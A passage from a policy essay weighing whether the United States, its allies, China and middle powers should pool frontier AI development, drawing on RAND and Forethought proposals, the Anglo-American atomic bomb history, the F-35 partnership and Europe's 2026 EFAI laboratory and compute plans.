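The objection is strongest against China because China could do the most with what it learned. It has large companies, experienced researchers and data centres of its own. New Zealand would be unable to build a competing model even if it learned every secret in the project. Japan and Germany are in between, and a later government in either country might try to build one.

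However, a member that left the project could take only what it had learned, not the chips and data centres that make up part of the American lead. China already learns from published papers, models with public weights and espionage, so the United States would lose only what China gained from the project beyond that. The project could reduce this loss further by starting with safety work and delaying joint work on capabilities, as Brundage suggests.

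### Who would be in charge

Sharing control of AI would weaken American voters' influence over what may become their country's most powerful technology. They can vote out a president who misuses it, but not a foreign leader such as the Dutch prime minister. The Action Plan also criticizes international bodies, saying that too many have promoted burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

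Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a sharper version of this objection in 2026. It argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, because AI would soon make repression possible on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would benefit from policies that protect American developers, but that does not make its concern wrong.

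In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) examines what leaders owe to their own citizens and what they owe to everybody. She argues that leaders may favour their own citizens as long as their strategy avoids irreversible catastrophe. Keeping the lead could meet this condition, but only if the race to keep it did not itself create a serious risk of catastrophe.

Sharing control could also protect democracy. Forethought thinks that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than any one of them, because each member will demand protection from the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This argument depends on the members being democracies, so it doesn't support giving China a vote.

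### Allies without China

Several of these objections are much weaker when the partners are allies.

| Reason to refuse | A project with allies | A project that includes China |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | The US shares profits and some influence but stays ahead of China | The US gives up its lead over its main rival |
| Time for safety | Pooled money, chips and talent might lengthen the lead | The lead goes, but so may the pursuer |
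| Slow decisions | Applies, and gets worse as more decisions need consent | Applies, with a greater risk of deadlock |
| Spies and learning | More people to vet; few members could build a rival | The strongest objection |
| Democratic control | Democracies check one another | An authoritarian government gets a say |

If a shared project included only allies, the strongest remaining objection would be slow decision-making. The argument for primacy would also apply in part, for Americans who want their country to be ahead of Britain and Japan as well as China. The other objections mostly concern China. The fear that Beijing would steal from a "CERN for AI", for example, is not alone a reason to reject one with Canada and the Netherlands.

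But an allied project would also do less about the danger that made pooling attractive, because China would still be outside and the members would still be hurrying to stay ahead of it. The United States could accept its allies as partners most easily, but it needs their restraint less than China's.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

An unsure government could put off the choice and prepare for several outcomes. RAND's 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends this strategy, which it calls "Freedom of Action". The strategy aims to preserve the country's ability to secure an advantage and to bring humanity through the arrival of superintelligence with its agency intact (summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473*, 2026).

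RAND sorts the strategies into three groups. The first accepts a future with advanced AI and has three options. Under dominance, the United States leads development and suppresses other programmes. Under co-development, it leads a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute, shared governance and monitoring. Preparedness relies on voluntary commitments, independent testing and the ability to recover from accidents.

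The second family aims to prevent dangerous AI from being built. It includes a verified global moratorium and a harsher policy of deterrence, in which the United States halts its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroys foreign programmes. The last resort is to build isolated settlements where some people could survive. Acceleration, the only strategy in the third family, relies on markets and rapid trial and error to produce safety as AI develops.

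The best choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows.

| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development is easier to justify |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain it, or protect civilisation in some other way |
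| Can people cooperate to restrain development? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one actor gain a decisive lead? | Going alone may be sensible, if the US can stay dominant | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while one side holds back |

Co-development looks best if coexistence and cooperation are both possible but no country can gain a decisive lead. If one can, dominance may look better. Washington cannot settle these questions now, so RAND recommends funding measures that would be useful under several of the possible answers, including safety research, better knowledge of who has how much compute, technology for verifying agreements, security agencies that can use AI, and emergency plans.

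For example, if the United States decided in 2029 that it wanted a joint project with China, it would need a way to detect secret training runs, and engineers might need years to develop one. The same verification tools would also work for a moratorium. Suppose they cost $5 billion, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the United States will want an agreement worth $500 billion that is impossible without them. The expected benefit is $50 billion, ten times the cost, even though the tools will probably never be used.

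Clark's list of strategies doesn't include pooling development with allies alone. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would fall somewhere between dominance and co-development. This gap is significant for allied governments because a plan that allows for either fighting China or working with it could still leave them without a project to join.

Waiting also weakens some options, such as the allies' threat to withhold chips. Companies will keep building while officials prepare, so a strategy of keeping every option open can turn into acceleration by default. Clark thinks most American policy is already acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts.

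Other RAND work treats preparation as more important than winning the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who disagree about strategy should still want a way for humans to live with AI while keeping meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to achieve this. The United States could pursue all of these goals with a purely national programme, but it would have to talk to China.

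### Why China would keep its own programme

China's leaders also have an AI programme to protect. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a strategic technology and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It expected AI to drive growth and ease the burdens of an ageing population, and wanted it to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in the public mood. A government with that last aim would not want foreign board members deciding what its models may do.

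Xi Jinping has also argued that China cannot depend on other countries for key technologies. In 2018 he told Chinese scientists that the country could not get them by asking, buying or begging. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, he called for China to be self-reliant and mobilise resources nationwide, with advanced chips and basic software among the priorities.

American policy since 2022 gives a Chinese official plenty of evidence that an American-led project might cut off China's access. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China that year. It has since relaxed some of the limits on chips, but the Action Plan calls for new controls on the parts inside chipmaking machines. If an American-led project cut off chips one year, the official would have reason to expect it to cut off models the next.

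Xi also called for wide international cooperation at the 2025 meeting, and said that AI could be a public good for the world. China can do this and still keep a national programme, by publishing models and joining talks on rules while developing its best systems at home. To put those systems into a joint project, it would probably want some of the project's data centres on its own soil, where the United States could not simply switch them off. Forethought's plan puts half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, which do not include China.

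## The case for a lagging state to join, and its fear of staying junior

A country with no frontier AI company has no lead to protect, so a modest offer may be enough to persuade it to join. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster used for it will cost more than $20 billion. Forethought estimates that a single run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any middle power could sustain even the lower cost alone, because staying at the frontier takes constant experiments and several large runs per generation of models.

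Such a country can buy access to American or Chinese models, but the supplier could then copy sensitive data, hold back its best systems or cut off the service. This dependence is riskier for public services than for companies, which can usually change supplier, because citizens can't switch to another tax office if theirs runs on a foreign model. The country could instead download models with public weights, which nobody can switch off from abroad, but these trail the best closed models by some months and their licences may forbid military use. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. Subsidising a national company would keep more control at home, but it would be expensive and the company would probably stay behind.

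Abecassis and colleagues favour a separate project for middle powers because of these weaknesses, but the same weaknesses would also make joining an American-led project more attractive.

### What a member would get

Forethought's proposal would give paying members a share of the profits, some influence over decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips. It would also reward outsiders that stay "in good standing", which mainly requires giving up frontier training, so a lagging state would want to know what more it would get by paying to join.

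If Canada and the other seven allied founders split their 15% of the equity equally, each would hold about 1.9% and pay about $19 billion toward a $1 trillion training run. A country of Canada's size that stayed out but remained in good standing would get roughly 0.05% without paying, because Forethought's proposal reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Canada would be paying for its larger stake, so the stake is a benefit only if the project earns more than other investments would, and the chips and the vote are better reasons to join.

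Any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, such as which outsiders count as in good standing. An outside country's access to AI products would depend on how other governments judged its behaviour, whereas a member would help make that judgement. A government afraid of being shut out may value this influence more than the profits. But it is mostly the power to block decisions, because nothing could pass without American votes.

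### China's better alternative

China's companies already build models close to the frontier, so China would gain much less from access to someone else's. Forethought would let China join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. China could buy some of the 23% of equity reserved for later members, and would get votes with it, but its consent would not count as a founder's.

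China's clearest material gain from joining would be the right to buy frontier chips. The threat of losing AI-related trade if it refused might influence China less than other states, because it has been under American chip controls since 2022.

Suppose secure access to the best AI is worth 100 to any state. Canada expects 20 if it stays out, and China, which has its own developers, expects 70. Membership worth 50 would attract Canada but leave China worse off than if it stayed out. China is therefore much harder to satisfy, although the United States needs its restraint more than Canada's.

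### Why a junior place could be permanent

These figures depend on each member continuing to receive what the others promised it. A member might instead pay for years, close its national programme and then find that the leader still controls the key technology and can withdraw it. Suppose being cut off would leave Canada at 10 and China at 20, both worse off than if they had never joined. Canada should still accept the offer worth 50 unless it thinks the chance of being cut off is above 75%. If the United States raised its offer to China to 80, China should refuse if it put that chance above about 17%. China's threshold is much lower because it has much more to dismantle.

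The loss would be hard to reverse because much of the skill in frontier AI comes from practice. By doing the work, engineers learn how to keep a cluster working through a long training run and which plausible ideas have already failed. If a country stopped, its best people would move to the shared project or into other jobs, and its chips would age. Money might not bring the skill back quickly. Abecassis and colleagues attribute Meta's apparent struggle to reach the frontier partly to a shortage of leading researchers, despite its plentiful compute and data. They also cite the American effort to bring chip manufacturing home, whose cost they put at more than $500 billion over 20 years.

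Other industries have the same problem, but AI may add another. Once AI systems do a large part of AI research, whoever has the best systems will also improve them fastest, and a country that had stopped developing its own would fall further behind each month. Forethought's rule against members training models that could automate AI research is a sensible precaution against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but it would also leave a former member without the ability it most needed to catch up.

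Forethought's draft treaty is interim, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A junior member could hope to get better terms then, but by that time the United States might want little more from it. The founders' kill switches might let a mistreated member do damage, but they would not give it a model of its own.

The fear of staying junior is easy to exaggerate for a country that has never had a frontier developer. If it already buys its AI from American companies, it is already junior and has no vote. The fear is more reasonable for China, and perhaps for France, because the government would be giving up a domestic industry that might have grown. A member's engineers might also learn enough inside the project to make a later national programme easier.

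### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain joined a shared atomic weapons project as the junior partner, lost its access after the war, and regained it twelve years later. It had started out ahead. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, and that October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries might do the work jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and the chance passed. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger.

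Roosevelt's advisers had already decided that the United States no longer needed British help, and over the next winter the Americans stopped sharing information. British officials looked at building a bomb alone. They estimated that the project would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and thought the bomb would probably come too late for the war in Europe. They recommended approaching the Americans again first.

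Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Their countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information freely. On the design and operation of large plants, the committee would allow only exchanges that helped finish the bomb as early as possible. After the war, the American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could have from atomic energy.

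Britain therefore had a veto over the use of the weapon but no firm right to learn how to make it. In July 1945 it consented to the bombing of Japan. It had no wish to refuse, so the veto was never tested.

In a September 1944 note, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. American officials could not find their copy of the note, and Congress did not know it existed.

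The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for the information that Britain needed to build its own plants. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help restarting it. He and President Truman had signed a paper in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs, Truman recalls replying that he would not have signed if anyone had told him that this meant helping Britain to build a plant.

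The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, barred officials from giving atomic secrets to any foreign country. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days before.

In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. It still had uranium that the Americans wanted, because the two countries were dividing new ore equally and Britain was accumulating far more than it could use. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas but lost its veto over the bomb, and Arneson concedes that the Americans then shared less than Britain would have liked. In 1949 Washington offered to make American bombs available if Britain curtailed its own programme. Britain refused, although accepting would have given it weapons sooner.

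Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik badly frightened the American public. Congress then changed the law so that the United States could share weapons data with allies that had made substantial progress themselves, and only Britain qualified. In July 1958 the two governments signed a treaty, *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, whose preamble cites the substantial progress both had made. At a meeting that August, the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven.

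Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb came so close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But if Britain had accepted the 1949 offer, it might well not have qualified under the rule that Congress chose. Britain's own programme helped it much more than the promises of 1943 and 1944 had.

Even then, Britain remained the junior partner. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* describes how Britain first wanted hydrogen bombs to influence American nuclear policy, but the United States ended up with substantial power over British policy.

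An expelled member of an AI project would probably find it harder to recover than Britain did. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took their knowledge home, and a bomb stays useful for a long time. The bomb Britain tested in 1952, almost six years after deciding to build it, was well behind the latest American weapons but could still destroy a city. An AI model six years behind the frontier would be of little use against a rival's current one. The expelled member would have one advantage over Britain, because it could download a fairly recent model with public weights, while nobody was publishing bomb designs in 1946.

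### The F-35 partnership

The partners in the F-35 fighter programme knew from the start that the United States would be in charge. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), by the audit office of the US Congress, lists eight partners: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Denmark, Norway, Canada and Australia. In return for helping to pay for development, they got influence over the aircraft's requirements, access to programme data and places for their staff in the programme office. They did not have to pay more if costs rose, so the United States carried most of that risk. The partners were in three tiers based on how much they paid, and only Britain was in the top tier.

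Britain's position at the top did not give it the technology. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that in March 2006 British and Australian officials told Congress they would not join the next phase unless they were sure of getting what they needed to operate and maintain their aircraft. The United States and Britain reached an agreement on technology transfer that July.

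In late 2009, after the partners had signed, the United States reopened the question. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* records that a Pentagon official ruled out giving any partner the source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build the aircraft's software. The United States would instead run a facility to develop the software and distribute upgrades. Hunt's *Access denied* (2025) notes that even the highest-ranking partners still lack full access, and mentions recent rumours of an American "kill switch". A government that cannot read the code will find such rumours hard to disprove.

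Turkey lost much more. It took formal delivery of its first F-35 in June 2018, but the United States removed it from the programme the following year for buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system. More than seven years later, Turkey is still trying to return. *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Turkey's defence minister wants the original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms. On 1 December 2026, Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and would get the jets. However, *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the State Department said its position had not changed and that American law forbids the sale while Turkey has the Russian system.

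Turkey lost its access because of a purchase it made outside the programme. A member of an AI project might similarly lose access after a quarrel about Chinese telecoms equipment or a war in which it took a side the United States opposed. American officials had a serious security argument against letting Turkey operate both systems, and they could probably find one in those cases too.

Yet most of the partners accepted their junior position. Britain, Italy and others bought the F-35 without the source code, presumably because they thought it better than any aircraft they could afford to develop themselves. This is some evidence that a lagging state will knowingly join on unequal terms if its alternatives are poor enough.

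The F-35 partners, however, gave up much less than the members of a shared AI project might. Britain and Italy continued to build the Eurofighter with Germany and Spain, and Turkey could keep flying its F-16s while it developed its own fighter. Members of Forethought's proposed project would have to stop their independent frontier work, so they would have no similar alternative. A partner that lost American support could also keep flying its F-35s until it ran short of parts, whereas a state can lose access to a model hosted in another country's data centre within hours.

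## The case for middle powers to build their own shared project

Middle powers could build AI with one another instead of joining a much stronger partner, as Britain and the F-35 buyers did. No member would start with a lead that the others had little hope of closing, so junior members would be less likely to remain junior permanently.

The economic argument for a shared project is that countries can split the cost of training a model. Running costs rise with the number of users, so a small country pays less than a large one, but a training run costs the same whether one country uses the model or ten. Ten countries with $660 million each could train ten mediocre models separately or one $6.6 billion model together. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost about $6.6 billion, and conclude that bridge powers can reach the frontier as a group.

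The projected cost of about $1.15 billion for a leading training run in 2026 may be too low. Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion by then, according to the same paper. Pooling saves money at either price, but members would have to raise several times as much at the higher one.

### What the members would pool

Middle powers would begin with little compute. Abecassis and colleagues use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which measures computing clusters by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In October 2025, the known American clusters were equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, the Chinese ones to 231,000, and those of the other six G7 countries to 79,000 combined. Epoch can't count clusters it doesn't know about, so the ratio of almost 14 to 1 between the United States and those six allies is more useful than the totals. The allied count also excludes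 possible members of the project such as South Korea and the Netherlands.

Engineers can spread a training run over data centres in several countries, but chips in one place still work somewhat better. The plan is therefore to have a few core sites, fewer than there are members, so some governments would pay for buildings in other countries. The project could rent computing power at first, but Abecassis and colleagues want it to move away from foreign-owned machines because their owners could tamper with a model or cut off the service.

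Supporters of the project are more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the project would try to bring many of them home with good salaries and an inspiring mission. But the figure includes people who left for California twenty years ago and don't want to return. Citation counts also cover only published work, and the leading companies keep secret much of what they know about training large models.

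Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write, label and correct examples, and members could share that cost. They could also contribute government and industrial data that American companies don't have.

The project would build a general-purpose model that is good at reasoning and planning, and members' companies could license it cheaply. They would adapt it for hospitals, factories or tax offices instead of each training a model from scratch. Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers could sell reliability in particular, since many industries will not hand important work to a system they cannot trust or control. Appointed managers would run the project, overseen by member governments, and the founders would settle the membership and voting rules.

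The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which proposed the European "CERN for AI", has a more detailed plan for the organisation. The plan, by Petropoulos and colleagues, would divide research into two tracks. Programme directors would fund outside teams in universities and companies, while in-house staff would do the work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. Two independent expert boards would advise the member governments, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on scaling and deploying its systems. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a 2024 article by CFG researchers Reddel and Pataki, adds that participating countries and companies could receive dividends from commercial models, as shareholders do.

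The Public AI Network prefers to liken a shared AI project to aircraft manufacturing rather than physics research. Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison of closed models, open models and national champions from the network's *An Airbus for AI* (2025). They added a fourth option, a multinational partnership, which they think is the only one that offers both frontier AI and sovereignty at a manageable cost.

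Airbus began in 1970 as a government-backed Franco-German consortium. Its first airliner entered service in 1974 with American engines, so the partners did not need to make every important part themselves. But it took until 2003 for Airbus to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. An AI consortium would probably have less time to catch up, because leading developers use their current models to help build the next ones.

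### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took a step towards a shared project by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment.

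The EFAI laboratory will work on frontier models, aiming to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers. Its initial funding is over €1 billion, and it should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit and reports private pledges of €800 million over five years.

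The figure for computing time is less certain. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing), but AI agents write that site's articles from other outlets' reports, and this one summarises a report by FrenchWeb. It also describes the laboratory as open and says that it will study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world. Such a model might predict what happens when a robot pushes a box, rather than the next word in a sentence.

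EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers can shape a research programme, but a member government's influence will depend more on who appoints the director and who allocates the computing time.

EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it was due to launch in late March 2026. Like EFAI, the earlier initiative was to be a non-profit. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists physical AI and world models among the initiative's first research priorities.

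If the two are the same project, it launched about eight months late, though with seven governments instead of two. According to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, the cost more than doubled during the delay. CFG had hoped for partners from Britain, Canada and Switzerland, but none of the three is among the seven.

Governments give up little by joining EFAI. Private funders have pledged most of the money, and public bodies contribute computing time, presumably on machines they have largely paid for already. No member has had to close a national programme. France still has Mistral, its best-known AI company, and Germany still has its own competition for new laboratories. *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the €125 million competition, which is run by Germany's agency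 for breakthrough innovation. It funds up to ten European teams for two years, after which up to three winners could each try to raise €1 billion.

A successful winner would have about as much money as EFAI and want many of the same researchers. Germany is backing both a pooled laboratory and several possible competitors to it. This may be a sensible hedge when nobody knows which approach will work, but it creates the duplication that pooling is supposed to avoid.

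### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 GPUs running for a year. Reddel and Pataki thought in 2024 that a European institution would need about 400,000 GPUs (200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, with two GPUs each) to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

| Computing resource | GPUs | Multiple of EFAI's supply |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's reported supply | 11,400 | 1 |
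| Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 | 2 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | at least 100,000 | 9 |
| CFG's estimate of what competing by 2026 would take | 400,000 | 35 |
| OpenAI's target for the end of 2025 | over 1,000,000 | 88 |

EFAI's shortfall is probably larger once chip speed is taken into account. A GPU in a GB200 is more than twice as fast at training as one of Jupiter's, so if EFAI's computing hours are on machines like Jupiter, it has less than a seventieth of the compute Reddel and Pataki recommended.

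The leading companies have since passed that recommendation. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million GPUs online by the end of that year, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Both have had another year to build since then. Many of their chips serve customers instead of training models, but even 100,000 chips is almost nine times EFAI's supply.

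EFAI's resources would also be small compared with the cost of a leading training run. The private pledges come to €160 million a year, or about $180 million. If a GPU-hour is worth $2, the computing time adds $200 million. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, the year EFAI is due to open, so its annual resources would cover less than a seventh of one run.

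EFAI still has enough compute to test new ideas on fairly large models and to train a model that would have been impressive in 2024. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model that year, and Meta used about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. EFAI could repeat Meta's run three times a year if it ran no other experiments.

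### Gigafactories and shared supercomputers

Europe is planning far more computing power than it has promised to EFAI. The EU already has 19 AI Factories, supercomputing centres that give companies and researchers access to AI chips. They are in 16 member states, and the EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to them and to smaller associated sites, according to EU Reporter. Petropoulos and colleagues complained in early 2025 that the €400 million limit on compute spending for a single factory would pay for only about 5,000 GB200s.

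The proposed AI gigafactories are much larger, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build up to seven. The EU is offering €10 billion in public funding and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d'euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Brussels is providing €5 billion and that 18 member states support the plan. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

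*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when bidding opened. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five working gigafactories by 2027, which now looks very optimistic.

If companies build all seven gigafactories, Europe will have at least 700,000 more chips, well over the 400,000 GPUs that Reddel and Pataki wanted. EFAI's present supply would take up only about 11% of one gigafactory. But the sites will have other customers, and their builders will want to sell capacity to whoever pays. Governments that wanted a frontier project would have to reserve much of that capacity for years in advance, probably before the project had produced anything.

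So far, European governments have found it easier to agree on subsidies for industry. Nineteen EU countries plan to direct over €10 billion to industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). The programme is an "important project of common European interest", a type of scheme in which each government mostly funds companies in its own country. A finance minister can defend that at home more easily than a payment to a laboratory abroad.

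Some pooling reaches beyond the EU. In autumn 2026 Canada obtained access for its researchers and start-ups to Jupiter and other EU-funded supercomputers. Loupia (2026) points out in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still fall far short of the data centres under construction in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues also mention a project by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol that uses federated learning, in which several centres help train one model while each keeps its own data. Another of their examples is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories around the world to build very large models for science.

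These arrangements provide for sharing machines and methods but do not commit governments to develop a frontier model together. They would help a later project by getting engineers used to working across borders.

### Whether the members could catch up

A shared project could aim to build AI good enough that its members no longer need the leader's, or to give them a better fallback in negotiations with the leader.

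Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese spending in the short term. They hope better methods will make up the difference, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. DeepSeek is the better example, since McNeil reports that Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. EFAI's reported GPU supply is several times the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained V3, so EFAI could plausibly do something similar.

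A model like that would still leave the project's members dependent. They can already download Chinese models that are some months behind the frontier, so a project that spent billions to match them would mainly gain experience and a cleaner licence. Abecassis and colleagues agree that only models competitive with the frontier would make members less vulnerable, though they expect even a project that falls short to produce useful by-products, including skilled staff and good datasets.

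Reliability is a more promising target, because a hospital might choose a slightly less capable model if it made fewer unexplained mistakes. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations are 24% more likely to adopt AI if they view its results as reliable, but this doesn't show that they would choose a European model over a stronger American one. American companies also want to sell to hospitals, and they can use far more chips to test each idea for improving reliability.

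New designs such as physical-world models could change this if they needed much less computing power than today's systems. EFAI might find such a design, but if it publishes its results, as an open laboratory presumably would, a company with a hundred times as many GPUs could scale it up first. Keeping the work secret would slow that down, but EFAI would lose the openness that attracts many academic researchers. CFG's two-track design is meant to get both benefits by keeping only the sensitive work in-house.

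A successful project would also add another competitor to the AI race. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to encourage responsible development elsewhere, since companies would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. CFG thinks that non-profit status would protect staff from pressure to release models quickly. That is plausible while the laboratory is small and has no product. But governments that had spent €30 billion to stop depending on America would want results and might become as impatient as investors.

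### Whether it would win better terms

The members might benefit from their project even if they never relied on its models. Abecassis and colleagues think models of their own would give bridge powers "valuable cards" in negotiations over AI. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, written in 2026 by a group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer, predicts that the wealth and strategic leverage from AI will by default concentrate outside Europe.

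Suppose Canada expects a benefit of 20 if it stays outside an American-led project, and the United States would offer membership worth at most 60. If they split the difference, Canada gets 40. Now suppose Canada could instead join a middle-power project worth 40 to it. Any deal with the United States would then have to fall between 40 and 60, and an even split would give Canada 50. The middle-power project would improve Canada's deal by 10 even though Canada would leave it to join the American one, so as a bargaining tool it is worth building only if Canada's share of the cost is below 10. If the middle-power project were worth 65 to Canada, there would be no deal, because the United States would not offer that much. That outcome would suit Canada but disappoint anyone who wanted a single worldwide project.

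The United States could also approach the members one at a time. If the middle-power project is worth 40 to each member while all seven take part but only 30 after three have left, the first to leave can demand a little more than 40, while the last may have to accept a little more than 30. Each government therefore has a reason to leave first. A promise to negotiate only as a group would prevent this if members kept it. EU countries negotiate trade agreements together through the Commission, but they have kept much more national control over defence and intelligence, which a deal on frontier AI would almost certainly involve.

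The leader also has some control over how good the alternative is. Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips will still be American, and Abecassis and colleagues assume in their plan that the United States will keep selling them. It probably will as long as the project looks like a good customer, since current American policy is to sell allies as much of its technology as possible. A project that came close to matching American models would give its members more bargaining power, but it would also give Washington more reason to restrict chip sales to it.

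At its present size, EFAI gives the United States little reason to make concessions. An open laboratory can't bargain with its published results, because the Americans will already have them. The United States might offer something in return for the staff's knowledge, though it could also try to hire them individually. Several of EFAI's members have more to bargain with outside the laboratory, above all the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines.

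Timing makes the bargaining case harder to make. EFAI will have little to show when it opens in 2027, and the cost of frontier models may then grow much faster than its funding. In 1942, Sir John Anderson warned that Britain's early atomic work was a dwindling asset. His warning could also apply to EFAI unless its members add money quickly or the laboratory makes a discovery that others cannot easily copy.

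But even a small laboratory could make its members better negotiators. A government considering an American offer needs to know whether the model it would receive is the best one, whether the safety tests are meaningful, and whether a promised kill switch would work. Engineers who have trained large models are much more likely to be able to answer these questions.

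## The case for joint limits without a joint laboratory

An agreement between the United States and China might slow their AI development without requiring them to build anything together, whereas a laboratory run by middle powers would not slow either country. States could agree to limit how capable an AI system anyone may train, inspect each other's data centres and leave the training to their own companies. If that removed most of the danger, a shared project would require governments to give up control that they could safely keep.

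### A rising ceiling or a halt

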